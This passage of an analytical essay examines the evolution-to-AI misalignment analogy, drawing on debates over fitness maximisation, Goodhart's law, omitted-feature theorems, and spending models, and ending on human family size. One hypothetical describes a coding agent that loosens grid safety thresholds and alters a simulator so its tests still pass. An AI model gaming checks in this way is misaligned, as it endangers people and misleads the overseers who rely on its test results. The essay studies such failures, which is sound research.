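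A tyrant with rivals still has to spend most of his effort on staying alive, so he is only a partial test. But wealth and power do make it much easier to raise extra children, and most rich and powerful people have few extra, though a few have many. The record fits a moderate wish for children that competes with other wishes, not a wish for as many as possible.

TekhneMakre said that there are "temporarily" more copies of DNA. Cannell objected that "temporary" assumes the conclusion, and that everything is temporary on a long enough timescale. He is right about the word, since the growth might never be reversed. But TekhneMakre can delete it and keep the rest of the sentence. The claim that people multiplied mainly as a by-product of seeking other things is about the past, so its truth doesn't depend on what happens next.

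Without the word, though, TekhneMakre has shown less. A by-product can last as long as the conditions that produce it. If powerful groups always need many people, human numbers may stay high forever even though nobody aims for that. TekhneMakre therefore needs a reason to think the need will end. *The Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026) describes a general way this could happen. A process of growth that isn't directed at anyone's interests may at first benefit some class of agents, because the easiest way to keep growing is to use them and satisfy their preferences. As the process advances, better means of growth replace them and the benefits stop. The essay is about whether economic and evolutionary growth will keep benefiting people, but the same reasoning applies to genes. Ambitious people have had to rely on other people as workers and soldiers, which has helped human genes, and machines could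 take over both jobs. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet seen it run to completion.

### Offers that a fitness maximiser would accept

Since nobody can remove every constraint in practice, Soares uses thought experiments. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mental module. Soares supposes that this enjoyment evolved partly because it led people to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module would achieve the same thing by calculation, and with more foresight than the instinct. In case you fear that potential partners would find you dull, the offer also includes enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse, and he asks readers to notice whether their own objections have anything to do with how many children, nieces and nephews they would have.

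Soares's sharper offer is to kill you and use your atoms to spread your genes. Refusing shows that you are not purely a fitness maximiser, but it doesn't show how little you care about fitness, because a strong wish to stay alive could outweigh almost anything. Soares therefore adds that he would gladly be killed and replaced by something that used his atoms to bring about what he would want on full reflection, partly because he would expect it to rebuild him before long. In his case, then, the offer to spread his genes is unattractive because of its goal, not because he would die.

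The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives an example that involves neither death nor the loss of pleasure. Suppose a treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for much longer, with no personality change or harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it. They expect that some people would hold out at first, but that nearly everyone would take it once it was cheap and had proved reliable. They conclude that people like having children and families and do not care about propagating DNA.

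PashaKamyshev, a commenter on Soares's post, gave the opposite answers. They would consider giving up visual enjoyment for ten extra children, if having them were painless and the children had enough resources for a good start in life. They also care that the children have genomes, dislike genetic engineering, and point out that soldiers do die for their families and nations. These answers are a reminder that Soares and his readers are a small sample. PashaKamyshev had agreed with Soares eight years earlier and changed their mind after marrying and having a child, which also bears on whether aims last. But someone maximising genetic fitness would not have insisted on painlessness or on so good a start for every child, so fitness is still one of several aims for PashaKamyshev.

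Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction by generalizing from history. They argue that every time a technology has let people get more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, humanity has "taken the bargain". They expect people to do the same if it becomes possible to trade genomes for long and healthy lives.

The pattern is real, but dynomight notes that people also use technology to have children, by freezing eggs and sperm and going through difficult fertility treatment, and that they adopt at great cost. One of dynomight's readers argued that people refuse substitutes in certain parts of life. Most would happily eat sweets with no calories, and a pill that gives the sensations of sex without children is socially acceptable, but a pill that gives the feelings of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong. If so, we can't assume that people will use every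 technology that separates a pleasure from its old biological function.

But this objection doesn't show that people would keep DNA. A child who has had the treatment is still a real child whom the parents can raise and love, so an aversion to fake children gives nobody a reason to refuse the treatment. The objection counts against a forecast that people will stop having children, but Yudkowsky and Soares's example doesn't depend on that forecast.

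### Whether the answers reveal anything

Martin Randall argued in the comments on So8res's post that nobody can find out what an intelligence is optimising for by asking it what it would do in hypothetical cases. Today, a person who said they would give up enjoying beauty to have more offspring would put off partners and friends, and so would probably have fewer offspring. A fitness maximiser asked whether it would make that trade would therefore say no, just like everyone else.

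Flint replied that people can still ask themselves the question in private. Randall answered that people are imperfect liars, so a mind built to maximise fitness might do better to believe the acceptable answer than to fake it. People who suspected they would find something shameful might avoid looking. Randall added that this isn't specific to fitness, because most people say and think socially acceptable things whatever they value.

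Randall is right that if a maximiser and an ordinary person would both say no, we can't tell them apart by that answer. But Randall's reply changes the hypothesis, which is now that a person sincerely wants beauty and long life while something hidden inside them pursues fitness. We can test for the hidden part by looking at what people do when they can privately make a choice that others would disapprove of. Anonymous sperm donation is a good case, and TekhneMakre raised it in the same thread, asking how many men had even had their sperm tested.

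Randall also found that sperm banks accept between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants. Customers pass over many of those accepted, and donors have to abstain from orgasm before each visit, which makes it harder to find a partner. Randall still counted men's lack of interest in donating as evidence against fitness maximisation, but thought it less conclusive than it first appears. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a bank accepts 5 per cent of applicants, customers choose half of those, and a chosen donor has ten children. An application is then worth a quarter of a child on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 10). That is far less than ten children, but it is a lot for an afternoon's effort, and a man who passed the first tests would know that his odds had improved.

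The hypotheticals are therefore weak evidence on their own, but stronger when people's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Randall's objection also applies less to the DNA treatment than to the offer to remove a sense of beauty. Society already approves of wanting one's own biological children, so parents who cared about their child keeping their DNA would have little reason to hide it.

### What selection favoured

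It also isn't obvious that losing DNA through the treatment is a loss of fitness, which leaves a gap in the case against humans. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* discusses the passage where Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and then ask, "But genes, specifically?" peralice answers that passing on traits is what propagating genes means. Biologists use the word "gene" both for a basic unit of heredity and for a stretch of DNA. Selection spreads inherited traits. If it favoured the DNA molecule as such, animals could gain a great deal by packing several spare copies of their genome into every cell, which would take almost no resources. They don't do this, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus that holds their DNA. peralice grants that the distinction is less clear for viruses and for stretches of DNA that copy themselves around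 the genome.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example doesn't specify whether the new machinery passes the parents' traits to later generations as faithfully as DNA did. If it does, then by peralice's standard nothing important has been lost. If every child instead receives the same engineered machinery, the parents' inherited traits disappear along with the DNA. A better test is whether parents would exchange a third of the traits their child inherits from them for better traits from strangers. Some parents surely would, but the answer is much less obvious than when only the molecule changes.

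Steven Byrnes, who later wrote the long review of this debate, made the ambiguity general in the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The history of evolution so far, he says, is exactly what you would get from an algorithm that rewards genes for

- future copies in literal DNA molecules in the physical world,
- copies in the physical world or in accurate simulations, or
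- copies in DNA or in anything that works like it, whatever the chemistry,

and the list goes on for ever. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and had made the same point about genomes and information, calls this an identifiability problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar riddle about colour. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions about the emeralds we have yet to dig up.

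Cannell thinks that clearly only the information in DNA matters, not the medium that stores it. He adds that a posthuman civilisation would probably run simulations of its ancestors, which would preserve that information and multiply it enormously. Under his own rule, this prediction is speculation and can't count as evidence of success. A commenter also warned him that if "DNA" is defined loosely enough, almost any future will count as a success for evolution.

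In a 2024 essay, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist. That includes genes that make bodies reproduce, but also memorable ideas, easily copied tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. If people were selected for existing, she thinks humanity may be doing astonishingly well, because it has a fair chance of spreading to other stars and galaxies, which very few things could ever do. Grace allows that a species obsessed with its own survival would do better, and that humans could still destroy themselves.

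Each of the possible targets gives a different verdict on the same futures.

| Imagined future | Copies of human DNA | Copies of inherited information | Continued existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in ordinary bodies settle other planets | High | High | High |
| People replace DNA with machinery that carries the same traits | Zero | High | High |
| People move into computers and redesign themselves until nothing inherited is left | Zero | Zero | High |
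| AI destroys humanity and lasts for billions of years | Zero | Zero | Zero for humans, high for their creation |

Gwern objected to Grace that selection rewards relative success, as in TekhneMakre's example of gene A. Biologists summarise how a trait changes over one generation with an equation due to George Price,

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*),

where *z* measures the trait in each individual, *w* is the individual's number of offspring, a bar marks an average, and the last term covers differences between parents and their offspring. As Gwern pointed out, no term rewards total existence. To check this, double everyone's offspring. Both sides of the equation double and the change in the trait stays the same, so a growing population and a shrinking one can evolve in exactly the same way.

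Wikipedia's *Selection by survival* describes a wider notion of selection, proposed by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and developed by Ford Doolittle, in which selection also acts on things that last without reproducing, such as ecosystems or all of life on Earth. Grace can use the word in this sense. But eyes and appetites took many rounds of copying and competition between genes to build. Sorting durable things from fragile ones does not produce them, so existence as such played no comparable part in shaping what people want.

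Her standard is also very easy to meet. One of dynomight's readers, who holds a similar view, accepts that humans would be doing what evolution "wants" even if rogue AIs replaced them and found a robust way to persist. A standard that humanity can meet by going extinct would not reassure people who worry about AI. Survival is also an instrumental goal for nearly any agent. A commenter on Grace's essay was therefore unsurprised that humans want to survive and spread, and said that AI alignment would look much easier if developers only wanted a system to pursue a goal of that kind. Human survival would therefore be very weak evidence about whether selection had passed on its target.

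Kaj Sotala raises a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He thinks fitness measures how strongly selection favours something and was never the thing selected for. Better candidates for the target are particular traits that people still have, such as a liking for sweet food or affection for one's children. He takes the human case to suggest that alignment generalises robustly. But this risks choosing the target after seeing how people turned out. dynomight remarks that modern people are also very well aligned to watching short videos on their phones, which nobody would call a success for evolution.

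### What this leaves of the forecast

Whether present aims support the prediction that powerful humans will score badly depends on the target they are scored against. If the target is DNA molecules, present aims support the prediction fairly well, because hardly anyone seems attached to the molecule and a safe replacement would be attractive. If the target is inherited information, the evidence is much weaker, because many people want children who resemble them and we don't know how much of that resemblance they would give up. If the target is continued existence, present aims suggest that powerful humans will score well.

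Byrnes thinks someone who wants to learn about AI should ask which target on the list is most like the situation of future programmers, and that searching for the true essence of natural selection is pointless. He thinks none of the targets is close enough to be useful, except for arguing against someone who thinks misalignment is impossible. peralice likewise accepts only the weak conclusion that inner misalignment can happen.

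Soares, writing as So8res, had already granted in his original post that it is nonsense to ask whether evolution "really" wanted descendants or genomes. This doesn't reassure him, because an AI might likewise decide that the human wishes behind its training were too incoherent to settle what counted as success, and carry on. His point holds up, because the ambiguity affects how we judge the outcome but not how the system behaves. We can predict that people would accept a treatment that replaces their DNA even if we can't say whether evolution would thereby have failed. Moreover, TekhneMakre notes in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that humans, unlike evolution, have goals for the long-run future, such as a flourishing civilisation of people who make art and understand one another. If a system's training fitted both that goal and a hollow imitation of it, the developers would care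 a great deal which one the system pursued.

Even with the target fixed, people's present aims can only suggest which way the future will go, not how far. One of Cannell's commenters guessed that if AI goes well, the future will contain about 1 per cent of what evolution could have had, and suggested a similar figure for what humans could get from AI. Cannell replied that 1 per cent of the maximum is not a failure in most endeavours, since the richest people own perhaps a thousandth of the largest possible fortune and are not considered poor. Neither derived the 1 per cent from anything people say or do today. Calculating such a figure would require knowing how the gap between two goals changes as the agent pursuing one of them grows more powerful.

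## When a small difference in goals grows with power

Soares, writing as So8res, expects any mismatch between an AI's goals and human values to grow once the AI leaves its training conditions and optimises in earnest. He argues that "optima often occur at extremes" and that concepts tend to differ widely there. This is a claim about what happens when an agent maximises one quantity instead of another, so we can work out when it holds.

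### Why optima lie at extremes

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of resources between a target and everything else it wants. If each unit brings as much value as the one before, the agent spends all 10 on whichever use it values more. An agent that values a unit spent on the target at 1.01 and a unit spent on anything else at 1 gives the target everything. If the two values are swapped, it gives the target nothing. A one per cent difference in values therefore changes the share achieved from 1 to 0, much as Soares would expect.

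The result changes if each extra unit is worth less than the last. Let the agent maximise

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln *y*,

where *x* is what it gives to the target, *y* is what it keeps and *w* is the weight it puts on the target. With *R* units to spend, it gives *wR*. An agent with a weight of 0.50 gives half and an agent with a weight of 0.51 gives 51 per cent, whether *R* is 10 or 10 million. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a post whose full title contrasts linear with diminishing returns, argues that some of the behaviour people fear is optimal. It frightens them because they know something important about their values that they have not managed to include in the reward.

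A goal that stays close to the target's value everywhere is also safe to maximise. Let *u* be the target's value, which is never negative, and *v* the agent's goal, and suppose *v* is always within 1 per cent of *u*. The agent picks the option *a* that scores highest on *v*, although option *b* would score highest on *u*. Then

*u*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*a*)/1.01 ≥ *v*(*b*)/1.01 ≥ 0.99 *u*(*b*)/1.01,

which is 98 per cent of the attainable best. More power can enlarge the shortfall, but it can't push the share below 98 per cent. The agent with the swapped numbers escapes this guarantee because its goal gives high marks to options that contain none of the target at all.

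So two goals can differ slightly in their weights and still disagree completely about some option. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the possibility that small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic as one of the holes in that case. That depends on what "small" means. A forecast of large divergence is right only if the agent gains options on which the two goals disagree badly, even though they agreed well enough on everything it could do before.

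### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- **Regressional:** anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach drafts basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a good player but probably not the best one.
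- **Extremal:** selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a liking for sweetness leads people to ice cream.
- **Causal:** the person using the proxy breaks its connection with the goal by acting on it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions people who care about health but measure their steps. Someone who ties the step counter to a dog will raise the count without getting any healthier.
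- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals causes the collapse, as when pupils get hold of the exam questions in advance.

Regressional errors are the mildest, and *Embedded Agency* describes them as the easiest to beat because a careful statistician can correct for the noise. Soares's forecast is about extremal errors, which are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply only when somebody scales the system up.

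In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model a proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. An optimiser considers only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold that keeps rising. When *G* and *ξ* follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising without limit. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law because the proxy remains useful even as it stops being informative.

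Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 across all options, and we measure the goal in standard deviations above its average. The best of 1,000 random options scores about 3.24 on the goal, and the option with the highest proxy score can be expected to reach 80 per cent of that, or 2.59. With a million options, the figures are 4.86 and 3.89. The shortfall grows from 0.65 to 0.97, but the option chosen by proxy is still expected to reach 80 per cent of the best score, and its expected score on the goal rises by half.

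Optimising a proxy can be harmful, however, if its errors are occasionally enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest proxy scores go with lower values of the goal. An option with a very high score probably got it from a large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes optimisation turning from useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

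In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. With one choice of their parameters, the goal averages 1 over all options, about 0.0001 among options that score above 100, and about 0.000001 among those above 1,000. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, because of how the error depends on the goal. The result therefore depends on that relationship as well as the thickness of the tail, and nobody has measured either for the desires humans inherited.

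### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about goals that omit part of what matters. Its model is a version of the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved.

A human cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost function *C* increases with every feature. Each feature also has a minimum value. The human can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy goal includes only *J* < *L* of the features. The robot keeps raising its proxy score until it approaches the highest score it can reach, and the human never corrects it.

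If the robot settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits must be at its floor. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of that feature and gain something that it counts. This need not be a disaster, because the floors may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it becomes one. Let *U* be the human's utility, and suppose that for every number *u* the set

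{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for every proxy that omits a feature and every level of utility, however low, the robot eventually drives the human down to that level or below it, provided an omitted feature has a low enough floor.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If one unit of wealth always made up for the loss of one unit of health, for example, a robot that cared only about wealth could trade health away forever without making the human worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the harm to trades that are worthwhile at first and become steadily less so. They define a feature's sensitivity as

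(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

or how much utility an extra unit of resources would buy if the human spent it on that feature. If utility and cost are sums over the separate features, the cost of an extra unit never gets close to zero, and each feature's sensitivity declines towards zero as the feature increases, the theorem applies.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and then shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

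| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the optimization, raising the proxy also raises true utility. The proxy's last gain, of about 0.14 points, lowers true utility by nearly 1.9 points. Experimenters have measured a similar rise and fall in trained systems. The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. If each further loss hurts more than the one before, the total loss can grow without limit as the floors are lowered. For example, if two features must add up to zero and *U* = −e^(−*s*₁) − e^(−*s*₂), the best attainable utility is −2. A robot that maximizes only the first feature lowers utility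 to −148 if the second feature's floor is −5, and to about −22,000 if the floor is −10.

Human fitness cannot fall below zero descendants, so the worst case is extinction rather than a decline without limit. More importantly, the theorem covers a target that the agent's goal leaves out, not one it gives too little weight. If people want children for their own sake, their goal includes children, and the theorem does not imply that they will stop having them. It does apply if people have had children only as a means to other things, once children are no longer needed for those things.

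Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways for the human to end up better off. A robot that leaves the omitted features as they were can't do this kind of damage. The human can also keep replacing the proxy with one that includes whichever features are most sensitive at the moment. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the human can respond.

### How much a goal has to specify

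A newer theorem measures how much information a goal contains, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask only whether it omits anything. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who specifies a goal once, and an agent that then learns about its environment and maximises the goal. The goal scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly safe. In their imagined example, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a competent agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who noticed this could patch the goal, but couldn't have listed every such failure in advance.

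Their simplest case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into *L* groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome that its goal ranks highest in that group, so the goal needs a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. If a fraction *q* of outcomes are safe and the designer wants the agent to choose a safe one with probability *p*, the goal must carry at least

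*L* × [*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about the designer's real preferences. The general theorem has the same form, with the inverse of the chance that a capable agent could attain any given outcome in place of *L*.

Whether this is a lot of information depends on the numbers. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe and the designer accepts a success rate of one half, each group needs about 2.3 bits. A million groups would then need about 290 kilobytes, which is less than an ordinary photograph, while 10¹⁵ groups would need about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases require far more, because describing one complete outcome might take terabytes and the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

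The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other. Real preferences aren't like that, since a person who hates one blackout will hate a similar one. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form clusters of equal value, and argue that the number of clusters to cover could still be huge. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, and don't settle whether the result carries over to systems whose developers stop training them before release, or to goals that developers keep updating.

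They add a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which concerns an agent held close to its default behaviour, so that it optimises only gently. Under a mild condition, some goal carrying as little information as you like will make such an agent do better than the default. Fully optimising the same goal could still end in catastrophe. A poor proxy can therefore do very well at moderate power, so the success Cannell points to could come from proxies that will keep working or from proxies that won't.

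### Three agents with the same record

Imagine three farmers, Ann, Ben and Cath, who each have 10 units of resources and spend 2 on raising children. If the target is to raise as many children as possible, the best each could do is spend all 10 units, so each achieves a share of 0.2. Ann always spends a fifth of whatever she has on children. Ben wants exactly 2 units' worth of children. Cath doesn't want children, but without their labour her farm would fail and she would starve.

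Now give each farmer 1,000 units, and machines that do the children's work.

| | Level | Share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with 10 units | 2 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Ann, with 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 800 |
| Ben, with 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 998 |
| Cath, with 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Ann's result is a hundred times better than before if we measure the level, unchanged if we measure the share, and a hundred times worse if we measure the shortfall. Ben has done nothing differently, but his share has fallen by 99 per cent. Only Cath does worse on all three measures.

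As the table illustrates, the shortfall grows whenever an agent gives the target less than all of each extra unit. The share falls whenever the agent gives the target a smaller fraction of the extra units than of the units it already had. The level falls only if the agent gives the target less in total than it did when it had fewer units. A growing shortfall is therefore almost inevitable for any agent that cares about more than one thing, so predicting one isn't very informative. TekhneMakre's forecast that powerful humans will score very low is correct only if the share collapses. Cannell's test of failure is extinction, which requires the level to fall to zero.

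All three farmers would have produced the present share of 0.2, so we can't use it to work out which one we are looking at, and measuring it more precisely wouldn't help. Someone who began by thinking the three equally likely should still think so after seeing it. The expected level, averaged over the three futures, is about 67, which matches none of them.

Cath resembles the picture of humanity in TekhneMakre's argument about instrumental success. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error in the reward can cause this. In its central example, an agent gets a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final goal gives a reward of 1,000 and each round trip takes 10,000 steps,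 for an average of 0.1 per step. If the designer also gives 50 per step for being at a useful stopping place on the way, the agent does best by staying there permanently and never going on to the final goal, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the main one.

### When other things get cheaper

Technology changes prices as well as incomes. Suppose an agent spends a fifth of its budget on the target, and then everything else it wants becomes a hundred times cheaper while the target's price stays the same. How much the agent then spends on the target depends on how well those other things can substitute for it.

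Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is high when two goods are close substitutes and low when they are complements, meaning goods that people want together. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, the ratio of spending on the target to spending on everything else is

¼ × (*p*/*q*)^(1 − *σ*),

where *p* is the price of the target and *q* the price of the other goods. The factor of ¼ makes the share one fifth when the prices are equal.

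| Relation between the goods | *σ* | Share for the target after the fall in prices | Amount given out of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | 2 | 0.25 per cent | 0.025 |
| In between | 1 | 20 per cent | 2 |
| Complements | 0.5 | 71 per cent | 7.1 |

These agents also look identical until prices change. If flights become cheap, a couple who get much the same satisfaction from travel as from raising a child have a reason to have fewer children, while a couple who mainly want to show their children the world have more money left for a larger family.

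Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sensitivity, the utility gained per extra unit of resources spent on a good, explains the mechanism. When a good takes fewer resources to obtain, each unit spent on it brings more utility, which draws resources towards it. But the agent then has more of that good, so another unit of it matters less. With complements the second effect is stronger, because plenty of one good is worth little without the other. Ann's share stays at a fifth only because the two effects cancel, and there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel exactly for human desires.

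The forecast about human fitness usually assumes that technology will provide close substitutes, such as sex without conception or a healthy body without DNA. But inventors might also make it easier to have and raise children, which would have the opposite effect. Anyone who predicts the share therefore has to predict whether technology will do more to make children easier to have and raise or to make the substitutes easier to get.

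### Turner's coffee

In the comments under So8res's post, Alex Turner objected that the argument about extremes seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself who also values coffee at $40 a month and endorses this on reflection. If any mismatch gets exaggerated once an agent really starts optimising, Turner and this copy should end up badly misaligned, far more so than Turner and an exact duplicate, which he found hard to believe.

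Suppose the copy has $4,000 a month, spends $40 of it on coffee, and then becomes a thousand times richer. If he treats coffee as the farmer Ann treats children, he spends 1 per cent of his income on it at any level of wealth. The other 99 per cent of his $4 million still goes to values he shares with Turner. If he treats coffee as the farmer Ben treats children, he still wants $40 worth, and the loss becomes too small to notice. The second reading is closest to what Turner wrote, but on either reading Turner is right that a small mismatch stays small.

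But Soares is right if each extra dollar of coffee is worth as much to the copy as the last, while his other purchases bring diminishing returns. At $4,000 a month, he already buys other things up to the point where another dollar spent on them is worth no more to him than a dollar of coffee, so all his new money goes on coffee. With $4 million he still spends $3,960 on everything else, and he spends $3,996,040 on coffee. Coffee's share of his budget rises from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which no one could have predicted from his spending at $4,000 a month.

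Cath has no counterpart in the example, because Turner stipulates that the copy shares all his other values. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of an AI, or of humans considered as a product of selection. An agent might act on the target today only because it has to, in which case its goals were never close to the target, even if its behaviour was. Turner's objection refutes the claim that every mismatch grows, but it doesn't show that any particular mismatch won't grow.

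Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* raises a similar worry about people. As usually stated, the extremal argument sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be, so it seems to imply that humans are dangerously misaligned with one another. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most ordinary cases. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. The argument even seems to apply to one person over time, since reading a book or falling in love changes their values a little. Carlsmith expects many humans would do much better with such power than the argument implies, and he doesn't conclude that everyone is a threat to everyone else. He takes the case as a reason to ask when and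 why two sets of values stop being correlated.

Yudkowsky's best-known examples, which Carlsmith discusses, suggest part of an answer. Yudkowsky imagines removing boredom from human values, so that the future repeats one perfect experience forever, or removing consciousness, so that nobody is there to enjoy it. Both changes remove a whole feature from the goal, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, whereas a slightly stronger taste for coffee only changes the strength of one preference.

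Carlsmith also asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate, meaning that beyond some point it would want no more. This could help or hurt, depending on which values saturate. Ben's share collapses because his desire for children saturates. A hypothetical fourth farmer, Dan, wants exactly 8 units' worth of other things and spends the rest on children. With 10 units, he spends 2 on children, like the other farmers. With 1,000, he spends 992, so his share rises from 0.2 to 0.992 while his shortfall stays at 8.

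### Telling the agents apart

To predict what a farmer will do with 1,000 units, we need to know how the farmer's giving responds to change. Raising each income from 10 units to 20 would distinguish some of the farmers, since Dan would give 12, Ann would give 4, and Ben and Cath would still give 2. Changing income alone won't distinguish Ben from Cath, because both give 2 at any income as long as the farm depends on children. We would have to remove that dependence, or find a farmer for whom it has already gone, and see whether the giving stops.

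Cath's giving could also look the same as Ann's. If a farm twice the size needs twice as many workers, Cath gives 4 units out of 20 and 20 out of 100, and she keeps giving a fifth for as long as she needs the labour. A long record of giving that grows in step with resources is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting desire than it looks. It rules out Ben, but not an agent whose needs happened to grow at the same rate as its wealth.

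Prices need a separate test, in which the cost of the alternatives changes but income doesn't. All these tests cover only the options an agent has had so far, while an extremal error shows up only among options it has never had. To extend the results to much greater power, we would need to know enough about why the agent gives what it gives to predict how it would rank a choice that nobody has yet been able to offer it.

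## Family size measured against the fitness-maximising number

Biologists can measure the attainable best for a bird by moving chicks between nests. David Lack, a British ornithologist who began this work in the 1940s, proposed that selection had matched the number of eggs in a clutch to the largest brood the parents could usually feed. If each of *n* chicks survives with probability *s*(*n*), the parents end up with

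*E*(*n*) = *n* × *s*(*n*)

surviving young. Each chick in a larger brood gets less food, so *s* falls as *n* rises. The best brood size is the one at which another chick would add no more survivors than it cost among its siblings. V. C. Wynne-Edwards later argued that animals hold back their breeding for the good of the population, but Lack's arithmetic explains small clutches without any such restraint.

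Lack's idea predicts that parents left alone will raise more survivors than parents who gain or lose a chick. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) report in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that experiments on many species have given mixed results. Some birds do best with the brood they laid, but others, including kestrels, raise more young when an experimenter adds chicks. However, kestrels with enlarged broods are less likely to survive to breed again, and they leave fewer offspring over a lifetime. A brood can therefore appear too small to maximise fitness when researchers don't count its effect on the parents' later breeding.

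Researchers can't move human babies between families at random, so they compare families that already differ in size. These comparisons can mislead in both directions. A healthy or wealthy mother may have more children and also keep more of them alive, which hides any harm that a large family does to the children's chances of survival. A mother who loses a baby may have another to replace it, which makes large families look more dangerous for children than they are.

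### Foragers and farmers

The !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, gave anthropologists their first good chance to apply Lack's reasoning to people. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones recall in *Hunter-gatherer studies and human evolution* that !Kung mothers who lived by foraging had a baby only about every four years and carried each child everywhere until it was four. Richard Lee had calculated how the weight a mother carried would depend on how often she gave birth. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly added the food she would need to bring home, and their 1978 model predicted that four-year intervals would leave her with the most surviving children. Blurton Jones tested this against birth records in 1986 and found that shorter intervals went with more child deaths.

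Later studies of hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung, did not find that women who had more births lost a larger proportion of their children. Draper and Hames found that !Kung adults with more siblings had more children, and suggested that siblings help one another with food, childcare and access to land. Among the Ache foragers of Paraguay, short intervals between births did cause some infant deaths, but so few that mothers would have maximised their fitness with much shorter intervals than they had.

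These findings conflict less than they seem to. A mother usually stops breastfeeding when she becomes pregnant again, so a pregnancy soon after a birth can endanger the baby even if a large family doesn't harm the older children. A !Kung woman might have spaced her births well but could still have left more descendants by starting earlier or continuing for longer.

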